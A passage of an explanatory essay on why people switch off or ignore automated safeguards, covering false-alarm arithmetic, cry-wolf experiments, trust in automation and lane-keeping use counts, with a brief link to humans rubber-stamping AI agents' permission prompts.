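# Why people switch off automated safeguards, and what it means for human oversight of AI

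## What switching off means, and why most warnings are false

An automated safeguard is a device or procedure that warns of a dangerous action, blocks it, or prompts someone to confirm it first. The most familiar example is probably the kitchen smoke alarm. It is meant to wake a sleeping household in a fire, but cooking usually sets it off. After the third or fourth false alarm, somebody takes out the battery, which leaves the household without a warning if there is a real fire.

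People treat far more expensive safeguards the same way. Drivers turn off systems that steer them back into their lane, pilots silence terrain warnings, and factory workers defeat the guards on their machines. Programmers don't read an AI agent's requests for permission to run a command before approving them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have run experiments on this behaviour since at least the 1980s. Their results bear on AI because many ways of keeping an AI system in check rely on a person to read a warning or a request and decide what to do about it, and they do little good if that person has stopped reading.

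### Five ways to switch a safeguard off

Switching off, in the broad sense, is any act that removes a safeguard's effect. Taking out a device's battery or turning off lane-keeping in a car's settings menu disables the safeguard until someone remembers to restore it. A milder act is to inhibit the safeguard temporarily. For example, a pilot may silence the terrain warning before landing at an airstrip among hills. The protection should return afterwards, provided the pilot remembers to restore it or the system resets itself.

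People override a warning when they go ahead despite it but leave the system on. A doctor sees an alert that two drugs interact, decides that this patient needs both, and signs the prescription; the next alert will appear as usual. People also acknowledge warnings without reading them, as a programmer does who presses "yes" to every permission prompt. This looks the same as an override in the computer's log, but the person never considered the warning. Finally, people work around a safeguard, as when a machine operator tapes down the switch that senses whether a guard is closed. The machine then runs with the guard open while every indicator shows it shut.

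These acts differ in how much harm they can do and how easy they are to detect. An override may be sound, since the doctor may know something the software doesn't take into account. Disabling a safeguard because of past bad warnings stops all future warnings, including good ones. Acknowledging warnings without reading them and working around the safeguard are the hardest to detect, because the safeguard still appears to be working in the records.

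### Thresholds, false alarms and nuisance alarms

A detector measures something, such as the density of smoke or the distance to the car ahead, and gives a warning when the measurement crosses a threshold. Its hit rate is the share of real hazards that set off a warning, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe situations that do. Both measures come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking a signal out of noise. For a given sensor, the two rates rise and fall together. A smoke detector with a lower threshold catches more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast, while a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fires. Improving one rate without worsening the other requires a better sensor or more information.

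When things are moving, the timing of a warning also involves a trade-off. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones's master's thesis on collision warnings, describes it. An early warning is more likely to prevent a crash because it gives the driver more time to identify the hazard and brake. It is also more likely to prove unnecessary, either because the sensor erred or because the other car has since moved out of the way. Designers have good reason to lean towards warning early and often, because a missed hazard can lead to a death and a lawsuit, whereas a needless warning takes a few seconds of the user's time.

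Needless warnings come in two kinds. A false alarm is a warning given when the hazard it names is absent, as when steam from a shower sets off a smoke alarm. A nuisance alarm is correct but of no use to the person at that moment, such as a smoke alarm set off by cooking smoke the cook already knows about. An engineer testing the sensor would count only the false alarm as an error, but the cook may well count both.

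People do tell the two apart, though, as Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, found in a driving simulator. They divided 64 drivers into four groups for a drive of about 27 minutes. One group had no collision warning, and one had a warning that sounded only for the five events on the route that really called for action. The other two groups heard 17 warnings, twelve of them useless. For one of these groups the useless twelve came at apparently random moments. For the other they came with something visible on the road, such as a parked car straightening up, which then came to nothing. (Lees and Lee call these "unnecessary" alarms and keep "nuisance" for a slightly different case, but they fit the definition above.)

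Drivers braked for 35% of the random warnings and 82% of the explicable ones. On a five-point scale of trust, drivers rated their system 2.5 if its false alarms were random, 3.3 if it was always right, and 3.8 if its false alarms were explicable. When real hazards appeared, drivers who had experienced random alarms braked less often and had to swerve more, while those used to explicable alarms braked the most often. The systems with random and explicable alarms had the same share of useful warnings, 29%, but opposite effects, depending on whether the driver could see why the alarm had sounded. Lees and Lee note that explicable alarms may annoy drivers if they are frequent, and a half-hour simulator session cannot show how a commuter would feel about them after a year.

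### The arithmetic of rare hazards

The two rates describe the detector, but the person hearing the alarm needs to know the chance that this particular warning is real. This is the positive predictive value, the number of hits divided by all warnings, true and false. It depends on both the detector and how common the hazard is, and for most safeguards the hazard's frequency matters more.

Take a hazard that is present in 1 of every 10,000 situations, and a detector that catches 99% of hazards and wrongly fires in only 1% of safe situations. By most standards this is an excellent device. Over a million situations it produces the following:

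| | Warning | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Hazard absent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,098 warnings, 99 are real. That is just under 1%, or about 101 false alarms for each real warning. Most warnings are false because the hazard is rare. The odds that a warning is real equal the odds of the hazard beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. That ratio is 99 here, but the odds beforehand were 1 to 9,999, so a warning raises them to only about 1 to 101.

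Catching more hazards barely helps, since a perfect hit rate would raise the share of real warnings only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms matters much more. For half the warnings to be real, the 9,999 false alarms would have to fall to 99, which means cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. Even then, a user who assumed that a given warning was false would be right half the time.

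Conversely, a poor alarm can seem good when faults are common. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports experiments with a rather poor simulated alarm, which had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The experiments varied only how often faults occurred. One alarm in ten was real when faults occurred in about 5% of cases, compared with nine in ten when they occurred in about 82%.

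Figures from air traffic control show how this plays out at work. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, studied alerts at facilities that handle aircraft between airports. They estimated that 62% of the alerts about two aircraft on converging paths were nuisances, as were 91% of the alerts about an aircraft flying too low. In a West African system for upper airspace the record was worse still. Experts who went through eleven months of its short-term conflict alerts for *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) judged 313 out of 315 to be false. (Reports of this kind often call such a percentage the "false alarm rate". It is the share of warnings that are false, and a detector can score 99% on it while firing in only 1% of safe situations.)

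A detector can be worth having even if most of its warnings are false. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false, but they are still useful because leaving a building takes little effort and staying in a burning one can be fatal. If 1 warning in 102 is real, responding to all of them is worthwhile as long as the harm averted is more than 102 times the burden of one response. That is clearly true for a fire, but it may not be for a pop-up that warns of a minor drug interaction, in which case dismissing the pop-up is a defensible bet.

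### Disuse, misuse and trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard vocabulary for what people do with automation. Use is voluntarily turning it on or off. Misuse is relying on it so much that the operator stops monitoring it and misses its failures. Disuse is neglecting it or leaving it idle when it could help, and they wrote that false alarms commonly cause this. They added that designers had often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the hazard was, which is the mistake shown in the arithmetic above.

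Their fourth term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the result. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A landlord who fits the smoke alarm directly above the cooker comes close to abuse, and the tenant who puts the battery in a drawer is then engaging in disuse. The terms are useful mainly because they discourage people from automatically blaming whoever last operated the system. They are less useful for predicting what an operator will do. Trust, workload and risk all affect whether a person uses a system, but Parasuraman and Riley found that these factors interact, and that individuals differ so much that any one operator's choice is difficult to forecast.

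Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, put trust at the centre of the problem and give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. As a remedy, Lee and See propose calibration, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, say that when calibration is perfect, neither misuse nor disuse occurs.

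Lees and Lee adopt an account from earlier work in which trust depends on how well the system performs, whether the user can follow how it works, and what the user believes it is for. A false alarm with a visible cause is still poor performance, but the driver can understand why it went off. That would explain why drivers in their study kept trusting a system that was wrong 71% of the time.

Calibration alone won't make people respond to warnings about rare hazards. A person who hears the 1% alarm from the example and thinks "this is probably nothing" is already perfectly calibrated. To get up and look, that person must be willing to act on a warning they expect to be false, and the experiments on false alarms show that people find this hard to keep up for long.

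### Obeying the alarm and trusting the silence

People with a smoke alarm get out of bed when it sounds and sleep soundly while it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call the first habit compliance, the tendency to take the action that an alert calls for, and the second reliance, the tendency to take no action as long as there is no alert. Joachim Meyer had drawn the distinction in earlier papers. In its simplest form, it implies that false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance, because they give people no reason to doubt the silence, and that misses should do the opposite.

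Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge failed by leaving its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group worked without help. A second group had an automated voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

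Misses had the predicted effect. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students reacted in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect system (0.41). When it was silent, they watched the gauge themselves and steered worse as a result. False alarms hurt performance both when the alert sounded and when it was silent. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students who had no alert at all, apparently because they checked the gauge before believing it. They also steered worse than the unaided group while the alert was silent, when, according to the theory, they had no reason to look at the gauge.

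Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms spoil trust in the silence partly because they are far more noticeable than misses. A false alarm interrupts and irritates the user, who knows at once that it was wrong, whereas a miss may never come to light. On this account, the user then writes off the whole system as unreliable instead of judging its alarms and its silence separately. Dixon's groups were small, with eight students each, and Manzey and colleagues did not find the same spillover. In Manzey's experiments, students whose alarm was wrong nine times in ten still went along with the green "all clear" light, as long as misses were rare. This may be because doubting the silence was harder for them. The Illinois students could check the gauge with a glance, while Manzey's either could not check at all or needed eight seconds to do it.

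The Illinois result is a reason for designers not to set an alarm's threshold as low as possible. A more sensitive alarm can leave people worse off than no alarm, at least when they can watch for the hazard themselves.

### Crying wolf

People respond less to warnings after repeated false alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect after Aesop's shepherd boy. In 1984 Breznitz published a book-length series of experiments on it, using the threat of an electric shock. In one design, three successive warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock, and people could protect themselves at any point in the three minutes the warnings lasted. Most of those who did so acted immediately after warning A began. False alarms had so far affected both how afraid people were and whether they protected themselves, and Breznitz used this pattern of early action to design the next experiment, trying to separate the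 two effects.

Later experimenters measured how many alarms people answer. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with cockpit-style alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so they answered about half when half were true. The rest took an all-or-none approach.

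Psychologists call this pattern probability matching, and it is a poor way to guess. Suppose a light comes up green three times in four, at random. Someone who always guesses green is right 75% of the time, while someone who guesses green on three trials out of four is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 plus 0.25 × 0.25). *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009) reports that people match even with money at stake and no pattern to discover, and that many of them rate always guessing the more likely outcome as the better strategy once they hear it described. Matching seems to be a first intuition that people can correct if they stop to think, which a demanding task does not encourage.

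If a quarter of alarms are real and a person answers a quarter of them at random, the person catches only a quarter of the hazards that the detector found. Under the same rule, a person with the 1% alarm would answer one warning in a hundred and catch one detected hazard in a hundred. Nobody in these experiments faced an alarm that unreliable, but many working systems are nearly as bad.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while a red light flagged containers that might be faulty. They could not check whether the light was right, and responding to a false alarm carried the same penalty as ignoring a real one. When 10% of alarms were real, students answered about 16% of all alarms by the second half of the session; when 70% or 90% were real, they answered nearly all. On average this resembles matching,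 at least where half the alarms or fewer were real, but individuals differed. Of the 35 students in those conditions, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly every one.

The 16 participants who ignored almost every alarm were, in a narrow sense, making the right choice. When a person cannot tell true alarms from false ones and most are false, ignoring them all produces the most correct decisions and frees time for other work. Manzey and colleagues accept that disuse can be rational under these circumstances, though not with respect to safety. The laboratory payment scheme treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. They seldom are outside the laboratory, but a worker who hears a hundred false alarms and sees no accident is reminded daily of the trouble false alarms cause and almost never of the harm a miss can do.

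Ignoring alarms can even immediately improve people's performance on their other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task that stood in for flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. When the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and tracked better.

### The controllers who kept responding

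False alarms did not appear to cause a cry-wolf effect among the air traffic controllers that Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used real radar data from five facilities to examine 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft came too close. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond late to them more often, and no more aircraft came too close.

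Part of the explanation is that, in the same data, controllers watching the traffic often saw the conflict coming and dealt with it before the alert sounded. This weakens the study as a test of alarms, because a change of course around the time of an alert does not show that the controller was responding to it, and people who hardly depend on an alarm lose little when it becomes unreliable.

The controllers' alerts were also more accurate than many, with slightly more than half of them real and 47% false. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Getty and others in which people kept responding quickly as long as at least 39% of alarms were true, and clearly slowed down only when the share fell to 25%. The controllers' alerts were above the 39% level. The alarm-prone system in Illinois was too, with 40 of its 72 alerts real, yet the students using it responded more slowly. They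 still accepted 93% of the true alerts, so they lost mostly time.

The most persuasive explanation is that a controller can look at the radar screen and see whether the alert is right. Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of being able to check, though not in air traffic control. Their second experiment, with 80 students, repeated the chemical plant task but added a button that showed the true state of the container. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, no student ignored nearly all of them. Most checked nearly every one, and they made the right decision 98% of the time. In a third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

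Checking reduced how much work the students finished. Those with mostly false alarms completed about 61 supply orders when they could check, against about 75 when they could not. Students also accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10% risk of missing a real fault, a difference the payment scheme did not justify. People seem to start the job with a bias towards caution, and an easy way of checking lets them act on it.

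In West Africa, where 313 of 315 alerts were false, controllers can also anticipate conflicts without the alert. They have other tools, including one that compares flight plans and one that monitors whether aircraft keep to their routes. But the full paper, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), warns that where a false conflict alert makes the same sound as the warnings for low altitude or restricted airspace, controllers may come to disregard those warnings as well.

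The other problem with checking is workload. In the fourth experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students had a third task to do at the same time, and being able to check did not help as much as it had before. Bliss and a colleague had earlier found that a heavier load of other tasks makes the cry-wolf effect markedly stronger. Checking competes with a person's other tasks and is easy to drop on a busy shift.

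## Lane-keeping assistance in cars

When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, began checking customers' cars in 2015, most of the lane warnings were off, even though they should be relatively easy to tolerate because a driver can check them by looking at the road. In 2023, a similar count found 87% of lane systems on. Carmakers had changed several things in between, so working out which changes mattered takes some care.

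### What sets off a warning

Lane systems use a camera to find the painted lines on the road. When the car starts to cross a line, lane departure warning beeps, flashes a symbol or vibrates the steering wheel or seat, but leaves the steering to the driver. Lane departure prevention, which many makers sell as lane-keeping assist, also turns the car back with a small steering correction or light braking on one side. Some cars add lane centring, which steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane.

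A camera can't show whether the driver meant to leave the lane, so the software uses the turn signal as a sign of intention. On early Hondas, according to HLDI, the sister organisation of IIHS that analyses insurance losses, the warning worked between 40 and 90 mph. It stayed silent if the turn signal was on, or if the car moved so suddenly that the driver was probably dodging something. A driver who calmly moves out of the lane without signalling, as many do, gets a warning. This is a nuisance alarm, because the car is leaving its lane but the driver already knows. Roadworks can cause false alarms, because the camera may pick up markings that no longer apply.

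A driver who changes lanes without signalling can see what triggered the warning, as drivers could with the useless alarms they tolerated in Lees and Lee's simulator. But a commuter who seldom signals may hear several such warnings on every trip. Ian Reagan of IIHS warned that people may not accept the feature if they see it as a "turn-signal nanny".

### Counting switches at the dealership

For the first count, observers went to two Honda dealerships, one in Maryland and one in Virginia, and checked the settings of cars brought in for service. Unlike a questionnaire, this method doesn't rely on drivers to remember or admit anything. It only works if a car keeps its last setting from one trip to the next, as these Hondas did. IIHS's *Crashes avoided* (2016) reports that about a third of 184 cars had lane departure warning on, while forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a car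 ahead, was on in all but one.

The controls may explain part of that gap. Drivers could turn off the lane warning with a button near the instrument panel, but in two of the three models, turning off the collision warning took several steps in a settings menu. The third model, the CR-V, also had a button for its collision system. None of its drivers had used it to turn the system off, but there were only six CR-Vs.

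Cars at a dealership might not be typical of cars on the road, but crash recorders provide a check. For *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt examined the recorders of 150 Hondas that had crashed between 2017 and 2021. The lane system was on in 73 of them (49%) and the front-crash system in 149. These cars were newer than those in the first count and had steering correction as well as warnings, so it is unsurprising that the lane system was on in more than the third found there. The contrast between the two systems was similar to that in the service bays.

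IIHS widened its count to nine makers in 2016. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, found lane systems on in 51% of 983 cars, while the other safety systems they checked were on in at least 90%. They also surveyed owners and matched the answers to the cars. Owners who had turned the lane system off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary than those who had left it on.

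The most recent count is *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024). From August to October 2023, trained observers recorded the settings of 2,384 cars from six makers at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. They also photographed each car's identification number so the researchers could look up the driver's age and sex in insurance records without having to ask the customer. Lane systems were on in 87% of the cars. The last column of the table covers only the 99% of cars whose system can steer.

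| Maker | Cars | Main alert | How to turn it off | Any lane function on | Steering on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | Driver's choice | Button or menu | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo | 724 | Vibration | Button or menu | 93% | 89% |
| Ford | 325 | Vibration | Button | 78% | 35% |
| Honda | 374 | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | 202 | Sound | Button | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | 41 | Sound | Button | 56% | 46% |

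The 87% figure is high largely because Mazda and Volvo made up 60% of the sample. Observers spent longer at their dealerships, partly because the 2016 count had included few of their cars. Across the two brands, 96% of lane systems were switched on, compared with 72.5% for the other four makers. Counting each maker equally gives about 77%. Use has therefore risen since 2016, but by less than the jump from 51% to 87% suggests. Ford, Honda and Volvo each had a reasonable number of cars in both counts, and all three showed higher use of steering-capable systems in 2023.

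The sample was also limited to one prosperous, mostly urban region and to makers that had accepted an invitation. It left out every system that turns itself back on when the car starts, because the settings of such a car don't show whether its driver usually turns the system off. 254 of the Mazdas had a button that turns off the lane system for the current trip only, which the observers did not record. Leaving those cars out lowers the overall figure to 85%.

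Finding a lane system switched on is also weaker evidence than it seems that the driver wants or heeds it. In the 2016 count, most of the optional settings were still at their factory defaults. Presumably some owners had chosen to keep the lane system on and others had never opened the menu. A driver who leaves the system on but ignores every beep also counts as a user.

### Which systems drivers left on

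Nobody randomly assigned drivers to cars in these counts, so the differences between systems are correlations. A maker that chose vibration over beeping may also have used a better camera. Cox and colleagues adjusted for maker, mileage, the car's age and the driver's age and sex, but they had no measure of how well each system worked.

Their largest effect was for steering. Cars with lane departure prevention were 54% more likely to have the system on than cars that could only warn. But that estimate rests on just 22 warning-only cars, and the warning was on in all twelve Mazdas and only one of the ten Hyundais. The 2016 count is better evidence because it included hundreds of cars of each type, and it found a smaller, more believable difference in the same direction. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, cites its figures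 as 55% on for 358 cars with steering and 45% for 547 with warnings alone.

Ford drivers don't fit the pattern, although it makes sense that people would prefer a system that does something useful to one that only gives warnings. In 42% of the Fords, the driver had the warning on and the steering off, and only 35% had the steering on. Factory settings might explain this, or drivers may have liked Ford's steering less than its vibrating wheel.

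Systems that drivers control through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button (93% against 81% before adjustment). Some Mazdas had a menu and others a button, but almost nobody had turned off either kind, so the difference must come mainly from the other makers. The Volvo XC90 was the only model in the 2016 count with a menu, and IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) put the share switched on at 86%, far above the average. That could be because of the menu or because Volvo had built a good system.

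Putting the off switch in a menu raises use of lane-keeping assistance by making it harder to turn off. This is a rather blunt method because it deters both drivers who are mildly irritated and drivers who have a sound reason to turn the system off for ten minutes but can't safely search through menus while driving.

There is stronger evidence that drivers leave vibrating warnings on more often than audible ones. In 2016, 54% of systems with vibrating warnings were on, compared with 46% of those with audible warnings. By 2023, Hyundai and Kia, the two makers that still relied mainly on sound, had the lowest rates of the six makers. Ford is the fairest comparison because all three used a button. Its systems, which vibrated the steering wheel, were on in 78% of cases, compared with 62% for Hyundai and Kia together.

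The best support comes from a field test by General Motors and the University of Michigan, described in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016). People drove their own cars and could turn the systems off. Drivers of one type of car could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep, and they chose the seat by nine to one. The same camera set off both alerts, so the quality of the detection can't explain that preference. These drivers also kept the lane warning on about twice as much as drivers of a car that could only beep, although the two cars differed in other ways.

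Vibration makes needless warnings less unpleasant, and perhaps less embarrassing, since passengers don't hear them, but it doesn't reduce their number.

How well the steering works also seems to affect whether drivers keep it on. IIHS had a test driver let four cars drift out of their lanes, choosing makers whose rates of use had differed in the 2016 count. The Volvo and the Chevrolet, from makers with high use, steered earlier and kept closer to the lane. The Honda Accord and Ford Fusion, from makers with low use, crossed the line by more than 35 centimetres in over 80% of trials, according to Automotive Fleet. Four cars can only suggest a pattern, but this is the pattern we would expect if drivers' trust matched how well the systems worked.

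Mileage had a small effect in the opposite direction. In 2023, a lane system was 2% less likely to be on for each additional 10,000 miles the car had been driven, and use also fell with mileage in the 2016 count. Perhaps a few owners lose patience every year, but each car was checked only once, so the counts can't show whether any owners changed their minds.

### What drivers say they do

Surveys suggest that switching off is far more common. *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, a report by the consumer organisation Which?, draws on a January 2025 survey of 1,561 British car owners. Of these, 54% said they turned off at least one of five assistance systems at least some of the time, and 42% said the same of lane-keeping assistance. Half of those who turned off lane-keeping assistance found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

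The German Road Safety Council surveyed more than 500 truck drivers in Germany, with similar results. The European Transport Safety Council's (ETSC) *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% turned off lane-keeping, far more than any other system. About 32% had received no briefing on how to use the technology, and another 45% had relied on informal tips from colleagues. ETSC blames this lack of training for much of the problem. That may be right, but ETSC doesn't compare drivers who had a briefing with drivers who had none. Also, 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, and a briefing would not make these less frequent. Most drivers still considered the systems useful.

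Switching off appears less common in Australia. In *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*, Smy reports on a survey by the insurer AAMI in which almost one driver in five admitted turning off some assistance systems. Of those who did, 45% named lane departure warning or lane-keeping as the first system they turned off. That 45% has a different base from the British 42%, and amounts to about 9% of all the drivers AAMI surveyed.

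The share of drivers who switch off lane-keeping is 13%, 42%, 56% or perhaps 9%, depending on the study. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. IIHS recorded the setting at one moment, when the car was at a dealership, while Which? counted anyone who turns a system off some of the time. Both results could be correct. If 42% of drivers turn off lane-keeping, but each on only a third of their trips, the system would be off on 14% of trips, close to the 13% that IIHS found.

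The cars also differ. Many systems sold in Britain follow European rules, and Hyundai told Which? that drivers can deactivate its systems each time they start the car. An owner who does this every morning would tell a pollster that they switch the system off, but a mechanic who started the same car would find it on. Lane-keeping is also easier on a Virginia highway than on a narrow English lane between hedges. Survey answers depend, too, on memory and on whether people are willing to admit to switching off a safety feature.

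A regulator can estimate how many cars are currently protected better from the dealership count than from the surveys, at least for cars that keep their settings. The surveys are more useful for estimating how many people the systems irritate.

### What switching off costs

In 2022 American passenger vehicles had 6,836 fatal crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, killing 7,279 people, according to Scharber, who works for the US road safety regulator. Lane systems are meant to prevent such crashes, but their benefit so far has been modest.

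The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government. It matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. The analysts didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which it was hit from behind as a rough measure of its time on the road. Cars that could only warn the driver had no significant reduction in crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Cars that could also steer had 5% fewer of these crashes, and 9% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. For cars that also had lane centring, the reductions were 4% and 11%.

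An earlier study, Cicchino's *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (2018), found more benefit from warnings. Cars with a warning system had 11% fewer of the relevant crashes and 21% fewer with injuries, although the injury result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Cicchino included sideswipes and head-on collisions, which PARTS left out, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But the PARTS study is much larger, and it suggests that a warning alone does little to keep a car on the road.

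These studies count the cars that have a system, whether or not it was on when they crashed. Scharber explains how to correct for this. Suppose a share *u* of drivers keep the system on, and it prevents a share *e* of the relevant crashes when it is on. Equipped cars will then have a fraction *ue* fewer of these crashes than other cars, which is what the studies measure. Dividing that figure by *u* gives *e*, the effect of the system when it is on.

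If half the drivers in the PARTS data had steering assistance switched off, the 9% reduction in injury crashes would imply an 18% reduction for cars with it on. The system would then have prevented twice as many of these crashes if every driver had used it. If 87% had it on, the true effect would be only about 10%, and persuading the remaining drivers to use it would prevent few additional crashes. PARTS had no data on use, so it is unclear which estimate is closer to the truth.

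Scharber estimated that car models with lane-keeping were 24% less likely to be in a fatal run-off-road crash, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 42%. If drivers kept the system on half the time, the implied reduction while it was on would be 48%, with a range of 4% to 84%. Lane-keeping could therefore have little safety benefit or be one of the most effective safety devices in the car.

The correction also assumes that drivers who switch the system off are otherwise like those who don't, and that they switch it off as often on safe roads as on dangerous ones. Either assumption could be wrong. Crashes of this type are relatively common on fast rural roads, while the 87% figure comes from the area around a big city. PARTS found that lane systems were notably less effective in fleet vehicles than in others. This may be because company drivers, like the German truckers, often get no introduction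 to the system and turn it off, but the way they drive could equally explain the difference.

Many of these crashes would still happen even if every driver kept the system on. In an earlier IIHS study, about a third of crashes that began with a drift out of the lane involved a driver who was incapacitated, for example asleep or ill. A beep may not rouse such a driver, and steering the car back into its lane won't help for long unless somebody then takes the wheel. In the 150 crashes Wiacek and colleagues studied, the recorders showed no warning or steering by the lane system in the last five seconds, even in the 73 crashes where it was on. Most were probably not lane-departure crashes, since the researchers had not selected them by type.

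### When switching off makes sense

A driver passing a cyclist on a narrow road crosses the centre line to leave enough room. If the driver has not signalled, the system may treat this as a drift and steer the car back towards the cyclist. According to Which?, lane-keeping can fail to allow for cyclists, parked cars and narrow roads. One of its readers, a 75-year-old Hyundai i20 driver, said she was terrified when the wheel suddenly turned as she crossed the line to pass parked cars.

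Signalling would prevent many of these interventions, at least on systems that work like Honda's, and it helps other road users too. But on a street lined with parked cars, a driver would have to signal almost continuously. In roadworks, signalling doesn't help if the camera is following the wrong lines. In these places the driver can see what the camera can't interpret, so turning off the system for a few minutes is defensible.

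Better tuning would help, but it can involve a trade-off. An engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, told Which? that a car set to intervene sooner is more insurable but more annoying to drive. The systems that steered earlier in the IIHS track test did come from the makers with higher use, but the test car was drifting out of its lane every time. Early steering is welcome then, but it is a nuisance when the driver is deliberately going round a parked van. Smy reports that the Chinese maker Leapmotor had to recalibrate some of the assistance systems in its first Australian model after customers and the press complained that they were too sensitive.

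The greater risk is that a driver who turned the system off for good reason forgets to turn it back on. Most lane systems in the American counts keep their last setting, so someone who switches off for roadworks in March may still be driving without it in November. A system that resets at every start avoids this, but people who never want it have to switch it off each time. Mazda's trip button is a compromise, since it turns the system off quickly for one trip and the menu setting returns at the next start. Nearly all the Mazdas with that button had lane-keeping on in the menu, but the observers did not record whether the button was in use, so some drivers may have been pressing it at the start of every trip.

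## Speed-limit warnings in Europe

Since July 2024, new cars sold in the European Union have had to include a system that reacts when the driver goes over the speed limit. Drivers can turn it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car, so those who dislike the warnings have to switch them off on every trip. The lane systems in the American counts, by contrast, could stay off for months after one press of a button.

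### How the car finds the limit

Intelligent speed assistance needs the current speed limit before it can warn the driver. It can get the limit from a camera that reads road signs, from a stored map matched to the car's satellite position, or from both. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules, lets carmakers use any of these options, though the Commission considers the combination the most reliable. The camera can read a temporary sign at roadworks that isn't on any map. The map can supply the limit when a lorry hides the sign, or when the sign has no number on it, such as the name board at the entrance to a town. If the camera and the map give different limits, the number on the actual road sign takes precedence.

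Some limits depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, and the system may then assume the most common case. Signs can also be missing, vandalised or badly placed. The Commission therefore describes speed assistance as a "best-effort" system and leaves the driver responsible for the car's speed.

Carmakers can choose between four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | When it starts | How long it may last |
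|---|---|---|
| Flashing symbol, then a sound | Symbol within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound: 5 seconds at most |
| Flashing symbol, then a pedal that vibrates or pushes back | Symbol within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | Pedal: 12 seconds at most |
| Pedal that pushes back, with no symbol | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds at most |
| Less engine power | Within 1.5 seconds | Until the car is back at the limit or the driver presses harder |

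The symbol appears first, to give the driver a chance to slow down before the sound or pedal feedback starts. The delay is six seconds for a car just over the limit, five at 10% over, four at 20% and three at 30%. Someone doing 55 km/h in a 50 zone hears nothing for five seconds, then a beep that has to stop within another five. If the driver stays at a steady 55, the beep doesn't return until the limit drops again. The Commission capped the length of the warnings expressly to reduce annoyance. On a long motorway stretch, a driver who ignores the system hears a few seconds of noise, but on a road through several villages the noise can return at each one.

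### An off switch that resets

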